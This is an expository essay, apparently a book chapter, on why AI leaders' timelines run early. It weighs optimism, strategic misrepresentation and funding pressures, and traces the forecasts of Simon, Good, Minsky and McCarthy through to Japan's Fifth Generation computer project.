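Foster and Frijters (2012), in *Optimism, Information, and Optimal Disinformation*, offer a theory of why such a tendency might have evolved. They reject the view that unrealistic optimism is mere cheap talk. In their model, people enjoy imagining a good future, but it takes mental effort to ignore evidence against it, and the effort grows with the square of the exaggeration:

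best exaggeration = enjoyment of the imagined future ÷ (2 × cost of self-delusion)

Suppose two students each overestimate their exam marks by ten. The one heading for 60 will expect 70, and the one heading for 70 will expect 80. The stronger student still expects the higher mark, so an outsider who hears their expectations can tell who is stronger. This works only if both students exaggerate by about the same amount. Otherwise, the outsider could not distinguish a realistic strong student from a weaker one who deludes himself easily.

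Foster and Frijters argue that people with a high opinion of their own prospects also convey it to others, who then offer them better opportunities. They tested parts of the theory in six surveys of Australian business students between 2008 and 2010, comparing students' expectations with their actual marks. More able students deluded themselves more and worked harder. If AI leaders were similar, their early dates could be evidence of ability even though they were wrong. But predicting a mark a few weeks ahead is very different from predicting an unprecedented invention, and a student's ability is much easier to measure than an AI leader's.

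The theory also differs from the model of Brunnermeier and colleagues, in which optimists expect little work and put it off. Foster and Frijters expect optimists to work harder because they can already enjoy imagining the result. The surveys fit that prediction, but optimism and effort could also be correlated because students who work hard have good reason to expect higher marks.

### Strategic misrepresentation

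A leader who engages in strategic misrepresentation knows the date is too early, but a sincere optimist may name the same date and persuade the same funders. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a leader privately expects to finish later.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, has made the best-known case that planners mislead on purpose. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth about 90 billion dollars. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. Overruns averaged 28 percent, from 20 percent for roads to 45 percent for railways, and estimates had not improved over seventy years.

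Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest technical errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners gained experience. The errors they found did neither, so they concluded that planners were lying to get projects built. This pattern is evidence against random error, but it is weaker evidence against the planning fallacy, which also produces errors in one direction and persists despite experience.

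Approval procedures could also produce overruns even when the estimates are honest and unbiased. Suppose three projects will each cost 100 million, and their teams estimate 90, 100 and 110 million. The estimates are right on average, but a ministry that funds the project with the lowest one will see an overrun of about 11 percent. Funders who choose the AI companies that promise the earliest dates would likewise tend to select dates that are too early.

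More direct evidence of lying comes from Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar who interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport forecasts. Some told him they had revised their figures repeatedly because the results did not satisfy their superiors. These admissions show that strategic misrepresentation happens, but not how much of the average overrun it explains. All of this evidence is about costs, and officials who need a budget approved may have more reason to understate the price than to give too early an opening date.

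Some people defend low estimates because they can lead to good results. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own creativity in solving them, and that the first error encourages them to start worthwhile projects. He called this the hiding hand. Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested the idea on large projects and found that it fitted only 22 percent of them. In the other 78 percent, planners underestimated the difficulties and the benefits did not make up for this.

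Investors in new companies may still have little reason to punish a founder for finishing late, because one great success can pay for many failures. In the worked example, this lowers the penalty for a miss while support for a bold plan stays high. Founders can then set early dates whether or not they are confident, so the dates become a poor signal even though the investors are behaving sensibly.

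Leaders may also set an early date to influence their own staff. Foster and Frijters consider someone in charge who knows the true rewards of a task and can exaggerate them to the workers. Exaggeration draws out more effort, but that effort is a burden on the workers, so how much she should exaggerate depends on whether she cares about their welfare or only about output. A commenter on LessWrong's page *planning fallacy* asks why a paper written to a one-week deadline turns out as well as one written over ten weeks. If work expands to fill the time available, an impossible date might still make the work finish sooner.

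The benefit of an ambitious date has limits. Nan and Harter (2009) studied software teams whose clients had bargained down their estimates. Teams became more productive when the cut was up to about 20 percent, but productivity tended to fall with larger cuts. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) found that programmers made more errors when they worked to an estimate 40 percent below what their earlier work suggested. A leader may set an ambitious date to manage staff without believing it, and outsiders who hear it may mistake it for a forecast.

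### The argument over AI timelines

Jessica Taylor applied this reasoning to AGI forecasts in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She began with an AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, arguing that publishing them would speed up development. Outsiders therefore could not check the forecast. Taylor argued that several pressures push public forecasts towards early dates, regardless of the technical evidence.

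The most direct pressure to set an early date comes from the need for money. A leader who asks for a large budget has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if success is near. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, which won European funding after its founder promised to simulate a brain within ten years.

Fear of rivals adds to this. Taylor compared AI forecasts with the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which the US Air Force used to argue for building more. An AI researcher can similarly warn that a competitor will soon build AGI and ask for money to get there first. Taylor quoted 1992 reporting that some American scientists had overstated Japan's Fifth Generation computer project to get funding. A leader can make this argument without giving an early date for her own project,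 because she only has to say that a rival's is close.

Taylor also thought that researchers discourage doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided having lunch with him in public. More recently, some researchers answered the critic Gary Marcus by saying that he offered no solution. Taylor argued that this standard favours early dates, because a critic who must propose a better route to AGI gives people another reason to expect it soon.

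She thought people were mostly hiding their motives from themselves, much as the participants in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment seem to have done, rather than consciously lying. She allowed that a few researchers might have private evidence that AGI was near. She did not examine the technical arguments for early dates in the essay, and said she would have written something different, or nothing, if she had found them convincing.

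Scott Alexander, who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to calling this a scam. He thought that someone who honestly reports a biased belief is not lying, and that treating honest bias as lying would make the word useless. Taylor replied that a scheme can mislead people whether or not its organisers know what they are doing. The disagreement affects how much blame the organisers deserve, but a funder who acts on the date loses the same money either way.

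Alexander's other, more damaging objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards late dates. If so, a list of pressures in one direction should not change anyone's mind, because it would be just as easy to compile whichever way the overall bias ran. He suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Taylor doubted that anyone could make as strong a case for the opposite bias. She compared her essay to one side's case in court, though a court hears the other side before it decides.

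Other readers provided some of that missing case. One pointed out that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had described AGI as far away, and that many in the field associated early dates with hype. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, had reason to fear another collapse. In the worked example, such memories make a missed date more damaging. Scientists might therefore name later dates than they believe, while founders who need money this year name earlier ones.

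Alexander also observed that many people who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits or universities, so business incentives did not explain their views. Another participant answered that think tanks and universities benefit when a technology seems both promising and dangerous, because governments then seek their advice. Almost everyone who comments on AI has something to gain from some forecast. A speaker's motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't determine how many years to add to or subtract from the forecast.

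Readers also disagreed about secrecy. Some accepted that a researcher who knew how two technologies fitted together might speed up AGI by explaining it. One proposed that she could still publish a range of dates with probabilities, and say how much of the forecast rested on reasons she would not disclose. Others could then check the dates later, even if they could never check the reasoning, and a wrong forecast could damage her reputation.

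Another reader gave the Space Shuttle as an example of a rival misreading an implausible claim. By this account, the United States justified the shuttle with implausible estimates of savings, and Soviet officials assumed it had a secret purpose and built their own. A company that hears a competitor's improbable date may likewise assume there is a hidden reason for it. The company can't tell whether the competitor has misjudged the work, wants to impress investors or knows something important, so hurrying may look like the safe choice.

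The dispute also shows that a motive to exaggerate does not make a forecast false. Six years later, one participant admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. On this view, whatever the boosters' incentives, they were right in 2019 that most people underrated AI. The twenty-year forecast that prompted Taylor's essay runs until about 2039.

### Telling signalling from misjudgement

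The most direct test is to compare what leaders announce with what they predict in private. A leader who merely misjudges the work should give everyone the same date, while one who is signalling should give colleagues a later date than investors. It would help if leaders wrote down sealed forecasts that nobody could read until the predicted date had passed. Internal schedules, hiring plans and supply contracts can also show what leaders expect, because a company that expects to finish in two years has little reason to plan for five. Comparing public statements with surveys is a weaker test, because the people surveyed may not be the ones who made the statements.

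If a leader's public and private dates match, that would rule out deliberate misrepresentation but not self-deception. Schwardmann and van der Weele found that people's private beliefs shifted once they knew they would have to persuade someone. A better comparison would therefore use forecasts leaders made before they started looking for money. If a founder's private date gets earlier as a funding round approaches, without any technical news to explain it, the need to persuade investors is probably affecting what she believes.

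Another test is whether leaders set earlier dates when an announcement can win more money, recruits or attention, as they should if they are signalling. However, larger stakes can also increase honest misjudgement, as the rewards for speed did in the anagram experiments. To separate the two, an experimenter could pay some people for finishing early and others for convincing a listener that they would. Outside the laboratory, it would help to compare the dates the same founder set before and after a company secured its funding. Finishing first would still be rewarded, but the founder would have less need to impress funders.

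Leaders who use early dates as a signal should also respond to the penalty for missing them. In the worked example, the weak project stops naming the early date once that penalty exceeds 12.5 units. Such leaders should therefore give later or vaguer dates when contracts carry penalties or when investors keep records of past promises. Court rulings on Musk's statements matter because they help determine how large the penalty for a missed date can be. Leaders who sincerely misjudge their work should change their dates much less, because they don't expect to be penalized.

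Even this test can mislead if people can adjust the work to fit the prediction. One company paid its project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates, and accuracy improved greatly within a year. The leaders had raised their estimates to figures they were almost certain not to exceed, then spent the spare time on testing, training and documentation. Productivity fell, and the company soon withdrew the bonus.

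## The founders of AI and their forecasts, 1957 to 1973

The modern field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy took part, as did Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the usual account, that many people at the time predicted human-level machine intelligence within twenty years. Muehlhauser traced many of the published forecasts to their original sources. He concluded that some of the first researchers did expect it within a couple of decades, but that later writers often exaggerate the best-known examples.

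### Simon's talk of 1957

When Simon made his four ten-year predictions, he was arguing that computers had begun to solve a new kind of problem. Businesses already used computers for well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most executive decisions are not well structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find words that no formula supplies. Simon believed that researchers had started to work out the rules of thumb, or heuristics, that people use in such cases, and that any large computer could follow them too.

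Simon's evidence was thin, and he warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", according to the extracts that Conversable Economist reprinted. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. One computer designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer in Illinois composed music that one competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting.

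The predictions therefore started from very different stages of progress. Simon already liked the music one program had produced, and he needed critics to agree with him. Chess programs were still rudimentary and had to win the world title within ten years, which took them almost forty.

Only the chess prediction has a firm slip ratio. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Counting this as the promised theorem gives a ratio of about 3.9, but Simon had predicted that a computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it, and a mathematician had posed this one. His psychology prediction covered both theories written as programs and qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Most psychologists in 1967 wrote neither, and it is hard to name a later year when most did. The music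 prediction has no firm ratio because critics never agreed on a test for it.

Simon also said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date, so this prediction can't count as a missed deadline, but Muehlhauser reads it, along with the others, as optimism about the next few decades.

Some people who knew chess well doubted the date from the start. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes an expert who had read about the chess program behind the prediction and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". In 1968, the year after Simon's deadline passed, the International Master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) records that he won the bet in 1978. These players had watched strong humans play for years, whereas Simon was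 looking at how fast programs had improved from nothing. However, people are more likely to retell stories about sceptics who turned out to be right.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this sentence without its context, as *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) does. Muehlhauser read the surrounding passage and doubted that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face services.

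The context changes the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. People can have a comparative advantage in some work even when machines are better at everything, because comparative advantage depends on how much other work each gives up to do a task. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or make 2 repairs in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or make 1 repair. The machine gives up 50 invoices for each repair and the person gives up only 10, so a firm with both would have the person make the repairs. Simon used the same reasoning when he wrote that the tasks where machines had "relatively the least advantage" would stay manual.

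He therefore made two forecasts. The economic one, that in 1980 people would still do the jobs that need flexible movement and personal contact, was right. The technological one, that machines would be able to do all human work by then, was wrong. If no machine can yet do so in 2026, its slip ratio is at least 66 ÷ 20, or 3.3. Quoting the sentence without its context leaves out the correct forecast, but he did make the wrong one.

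### I. J. Good's moving date

Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, stated his uncertainty more clearly than any of the others. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which meant 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

In 1962 I. J. Good predicted that machines would be solving the hardest problems in science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he wrote only that a machine far surpassing any human intellect was "more probable than not" before the end of the century. In 1970 he forecast the same kind of machine for 1994, give or take ten years.

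Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his date 16 years later, twice the time that had passed. The wait he expected grew from 16 years to 24, so he had learnt that progress was slower than he had assumed. Even the latest year in his last range, 2004, was too early. All of his dates were forecasts for the field rather than plans, so the planning fallacy doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Minsky and the *Life* article

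Minsky's signed forecasts were longer-range and vaguer than his reputation suggests. In 1961, at 33, he said machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but "may" makes it hard to call the statement false. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the slip ratio is now at least 2 to 2.4.

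Minsky's forecast of three to eight years comes from a journalist's article in *Life*, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). Darrach also quoted him as saying that the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would soon reach genius level. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this was wishful and often said "give us 15 years".

Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, according to histories of AI Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". He remembered agreeing with McCarthy at the time that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying so dates from 1981.

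Darrach's article gives good reason to believe the denial. He misspelled the name of the robot Shakey throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described watching Shakey hunt through rooms for a platform and push a ramp up to it, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had been changing computers during his visits and had demonstrated nothing.

Other sources from the period also contradict Darrach. He claimed a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, put the program at the level of a good county player. Darrach thought chess programs would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, but in 1974 the good ones had tournament ratings of about 1750, while master level started at 2200. He also imagined Shakey exploring the moon for months without instructions from Earth.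 Michie wrote that planners of a Mars vehicle with such abilities thought ten more years of research were needed first.

The quotation would also mean that Minsky had cut his estimate from a generation to less than a decade in three years, while Good was lengthening his. Minsky may have said something similar in conversation, but the quotation is too doubtful to include in any count of his forecasts. The researchers' "15 years" is nearly as doubtful, since it comes from the same reporter.

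### McCarthy's ten years

The ten-year goal that McCarthy reportedly set at Stanford in 1963 is also second-hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec reported it in 1988, twenty-five years later, and called it "then-plausible." If McCarthy did set the goal, he missed it in 1973, and the slip ratio is now at least 6.3, though the goal may have been only an aspiration.

McCarthy sounded optimistic in the early years. At a 1961 panel he told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was "almost completely false" because it left out how quickly they were changing. In 2006 he said the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the organizers had thought. Muehlhauser concluded that McCarthy had probably once shared the views of Simon and Minsky.

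By April 1972 McCarthy had given up naming a date. He told Michie that human-level AI might take five hundred years or only five, because it needed fundamental discoveries that nobody had made. He repeated the range to a reporter in 1977 and said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". A range that wide is an honest expression of uncertainty, but the forecast can hardly fail, since even if nobody builds human-level AI, the 1972 version can't be proved wrong until 2472.

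The table gives the slip ratios in 2026 on the assumption that human-level AI is still unbuilt.

| Forecast | Target | Time given | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer chess champion | 10 years | About 4 |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 20 years | At least 3.3 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 20 years | At least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines solving the hardest scientific problems | 16 years | At least 4 |
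| McCarthy, 1963 (reported in 1988) | Fully intelligent machine | 10 years | At least 6.3 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | A generation | At least 2 to 2.4 |
| Good, 1970 | Machine far surpassing any human intellect | 24 years | At least 2.3 |

Every target in the table except chess is still unmet, so the ratios depend almost entirely on how much time each person allowed. Minsky's ratio is lower than Simon's because he allowed more time, and he may not have understood the problem any better.

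### Why the founders expected quick progress

Many early AI researchers believed that working out how people play great chess would reveal the core of human thought, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled in a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. If that were true, a computer chess champion within ten years would have meant human-level AI soon after. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also observed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov settled the point, because the machine could do very little besides play chess.

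The founders also misjudged which tasks were hard. Michie, who worked with robots, explained that people have practised walking about and handling objects since infancy, so they are all grandmasters at these tasks and assume that they are simple. An amateur chess player, by contrast, can see that a grandmaster's game has depth. Michie called research in robotics "a swift and certain cure" for the illusion. He thought that guiding a spacecraft to the moon and back was easier for a machine than walking to the tobacconist, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked.

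Early programs also succeeded on small problems, and researchers took this as progress towards solving large ones. In 1962, for example, Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected the same methods to produce the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

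Many methods that work on small problems become useless on larger ones because the number of possibilities multiplies, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn. A program that looks one move ahead for each side must consider 900 sequences. Two moves ahead for each side makes 810,000 sequences, and three makes 729 million. A computer 900 times faster can therefore search only one move further for each side in the same time.

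Michie gave an example of a problem that more speed would not solve. The task is to use 31 dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corner squares are removed. A program that tries every arrangement soon has too many to check, especially on a larger board. The task is impossible because the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. The same reasoning applies to any board with an even number of squares on each side. In 1973 no program could find such a way of looking at a problem for itself.

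### Dreyfus's objection

Before most of the founders' deadlines had passed, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the inference from success on small problems to success on large ones. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, had hired him to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led there (Brey, 2001). In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus traced the researchers' confidence to their early successes and their belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. That belief implies that a program that solves easy problems needs only more speed, memory and rules to solve hard ones. If it is false, researchers can learn little from success on easy problems about how far they are from solving hard ones.

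Dreyfus argued that it was false, because people use three abilities that the programs of the time lacked. The first is fringe consciousness, an awareness of things outside the centre of attention, as when a chess player senses that one part of the board matters before examining any moves there. The second is telling what is essential in a situation from what is incidental. The third is tolerating ambiguity, which lets people follow a sentence without first ruling out every other meaning. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that programmers could succeed only in the two where people don't need these abilities.

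As an example, Michie reported a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers know at once that "they" refers to the councilmen in the first and the women in the second. The grammar is identical, so a program has to know something about councils and protests to work this out. Michie concluded that machine translation would need knowledge of the subject matter, which was one reason many well-financed translation projects had failed.

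Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus mistook his own inability to imagine an algorithm for proof that none existed. Papert also defended Simon against charges he considered defamatory, though he mentioned being told that this defence was irrelevant because other people really had made false claims about achievements in AI. *AI prediction case study 2* calls the tone of Dreyfus's paper "famously combative", and that tone probably did not help the paper's reception.

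Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind after reading the report. He judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was less reliable on what would eventually work, writing that the two remaining areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", but the programs that now handle ambiguous sentences run on digital computers. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day, and the objection is much stronger on that reading. Dreyfus also argued against the founders' reasoning without offering a date of his own, so someone who accepted his objection in 1965 would have had reason to distrust "twenty years" but no other forecast to use instead.

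### What other computer scientists expected

Even in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky did not persuade everyone. At that year's panel, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had written about a period in which people and computers would work together before machines could do much thinking alone. An Air Force study group expected that period to end in 1980, which would have left about fifteen years for the partnership, but Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

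Shannon is harder to classify as an optimist or a sceptic. Muehlhauser counts him among the sceptics, because he told the 1961 panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, and wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". But *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". He may have thought that such a robot could fall well short of human intelligence, or his views may have been inconsistent.

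The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Michie published the results as a graph, with the warning that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of development. On when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, the answers were:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
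|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The middle answer falls in the 20-to-50-year band. If the answers within that band were evenly spread, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014, and the slip ratio would be at least 1.3. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) takes the median as the full fifty years, which puts the date at 2022 and the ratio at about 1.1. Either way, the typical respondent was much less wrong than Simon. Grace also found that fifty years was longer than the median in almost all later surveys, where people usually expected to wait thirty to forty years.

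When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the 1972 answers could still have come true. Fifty years have now passed since the survey, so if human-level AI is still unbuilt, about 59 percent of the respondents were wrong. The remaining 42 percent may yet prove right, or too pessimistic if they had several centuries in mind.

AI Impacts could not establish whether Michie conducted the survey himself, and his paper doesn't explain how the respondents were chosen. They seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Nobody appears to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

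Still, 63 people answered the question, while a later dataset of public forecasts includes only eleven others from before 1980. The survey is therefore good evidence that by 1972 the most quoted leaders had been more optimistic than most of their colleagues. But the leaders were not alone, since more than a quarter of those colleagues expected human-level AI by 1992.

The survey is much weaker evidence about opinion in the years when the leaders made their forecasts. By 1972 the chess deadline had passed, translation research had lost its American government funding and Dreyfus was turning his report into a book. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes 1972 and 1973 as turning years for the field. The respondents may have been as hopeful as Simon in 1960 and changed their minds before they were surveyed. No earlier survey of a similar group is known, and most early papers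 don't mention timelines at all. Some of those papers may be by the sceptics Muehlhauser suspects existed, but it is equally possible that most of the researchers who wrote them were hopeful and didn't discuss timelines.

### Promises and money

Two researchers later blamed some of the exaggeration on funding. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* magazine in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the enthusiasm of the 1980s would end in the same disappointment. Moravec told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA, the US defence research agency, much more than they delivered. He said they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. He recalled that some DARPA officials eventually decided to teach them a lesson by cutting contracts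 worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding. Its officials believed that researchers had promised a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built one that recognized English only if the speaker used words in a particular order. DARPA officials felt deceived, and in 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

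Winston and Moravec described the signalling problem in which a leader who stops naming early dates looks weaker than before. Their testimony is credible partly because it is embarrassing. Winston included himself by saying "we", and neither man gained much by admitting that his field had oversold itself. But Winston finished his doctorate in 1970, and Moravec was a student in the years that followed, so neither could report from experience what Simon had in mind in 1957 or 1960.

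The timing of the pressure to win funding also fits the famous forecasts poorly. During the 1960s DARPA gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Licklider, the first head of its computing division, believed in funding people rather than projects and let Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell spend the money almost as they liked. He had already written that the wait for advanced AI might be five hundred years, so he evidently didn't need the promise of an early date to fund them. The pressure grew after 1969, when Congress required the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose. By then Simon, Good and Minsky had all published their boldest forecasts.

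As money grew scarce, the forecast dates for human-level AI became later or disappeared. Good moved his date later in 1970, McCarthy gave a range of five to five hundred years, and Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The dates should have become earlier if every proposal had to outdo the last and researchers carried that habit into their public forecasts. The exaggeration that Winston and Moravec remembered may therefore have been limited to proposals for particular systems, such as the one for pilots, where an official had to approve a budget.

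Fear of losing funding can also make researchers say less. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss the dangers of machines with human-level intelligence. They maintained that it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that they were being disingenuous, partly because their funding was under threat. But some of them may have sincerely believed this, since McCarthy had told Michie beforehand that policy could wait until researchers understood the technology better.

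Memory is an unreliable guide to motives. The chess expert who laughed at Simon's prediction dated the speech to 1956, a year too early, and nobody can check Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970. Winston's and Moravec's statements show that people in the field saw exaggeration and connected it with money, but not that money produced any particular forecast. There is some evidence that it didn't produce Simon's, because he stood by his 1957 predictions in his email to Rapaport forty-one years later, when he had no grant to win, though he did have a reputation to defend. Historians could test Moravec's account more directly by comparing the laboratories' proposals to DARPA with letters the same researchers wrote to colleagues in the same months.

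## Two state-funded projects: the Fifth Generation computer and the Human Brain Project

The founders of AI mostly forecast what their whole field would achieve. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and Europe's Human Brain Project were closer to ordinary plans, because each had a leader, a public budget and a term of about ten years. Both combined a broad promise about intelligence with a narrower engineering plan, and the verdict on each depends largely on whether we judge the promise or the plan.

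### What Japan planned to build

In 1979 a committee began planning a new kind of computer for Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). The committee held well over a hundred meetings and presented its plan at an international conference in October 1981. Work started in April 1982 at a new institute called ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory.

The plan combined parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, with logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Ann is Cara's grandparent.

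ICOT's formal target was to build, within ten years, a prototype with a thousand processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, described this target in an overview reproduced by Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The plan allowed three years for the basic technology, four for the subsystems and three for the complete machine.

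The project's leaders also made a much larger promise. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, who chaired ICOT's main committee, wrote in 1982 that in these systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*). He gave no separate date for this, so he probably meant the machines the ten-year project would produce.

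### Who believed the ten years

John McCarthy, who had stopped naming dates for human-level AI by 1972, doubted the larger promise almost at once. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1983) discusses a book in which Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American builder of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems), and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that Japan would largely succeed. McCarthy thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work. He was much less hopeful about common sense, which needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, he was told "no-one".

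McCarthy's question about staffing was an easy and effective way to check whether the date was realistic, because a project that expects to produce human-like intelligence in ten years should have somebody working on its hardest part in the second year.

Feigenbaum had suggested that the project's technology could improve fishing catches and energy management, but Fuchi told Ahl (1984), in *Progress on the project*, that it was unrealistic to expect such results from the first ten years. He also described himself as a long-standing sceptic about AI. Many Japanese computer companies had at first considered the project too idealistic. By 1984 they were more enthusiastic, but they had still contributed only staff and no money.

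Other specialists discounted the plan too, though some said so only afterwards. In *Report on FGCS Project*, an evaluation written at the end of the project, Gallaire said he had never believed that large parts of the plan could succeed. He had run a European research centre that also chose logic programming, so he was not hostile to the method. His statement would be stronger evidence if he had published it in 1982, and McCarthy's review shows that he could easily have done so.

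### What existed by 1992

In October 1989 the project's leaders showed a 16-processor machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and said that a 64-processor version was too heavy to bring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), Japan had announced a computer that would think, talk and respond to voice commands, but this machine didn't talk. The leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had originally expected, and Fuchi said that parallel processing and the programming for it were now the main goal. An American computer scientist at Argonne thought the project was "pretty much on track", while the editor of a newsletter on Japanese technology pointed out that 64 processors was a long way from a thousand.

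The engineers closed most of that gap in the next three years. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives a final total of about 1,000 processors, but these were spread over several machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's Information Processing Society, lists five models and describes two of them, which had 512 and 256 processors. ICOT had also written an operating system and a programming language for the machines, and trial programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving and genetics.

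Furukawa's figures give a rough estimate of the 512-processor machine's speed. He expected a future circuit board to make 20 million inferences a second, a hundred times as many as an existing board, which held one processor, so each existing processor made about 200,000 a second. If coordinating the processors took no time, all 512 together would have made about 100 million, the bottom of the target range. He expected a machine that reached the top of the range, 1 billion, to be possible around 2000.

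The Fifth Generation project ran for eleven years instead of ten because its managers added a year to evaluate and improve the system. Measured against the formal target, its slip ratio was at most 1.1, which is better than that of the thesis students. Its engineers had set a measurable goal in a technology they largely understood, and they came close to meeting it on time.

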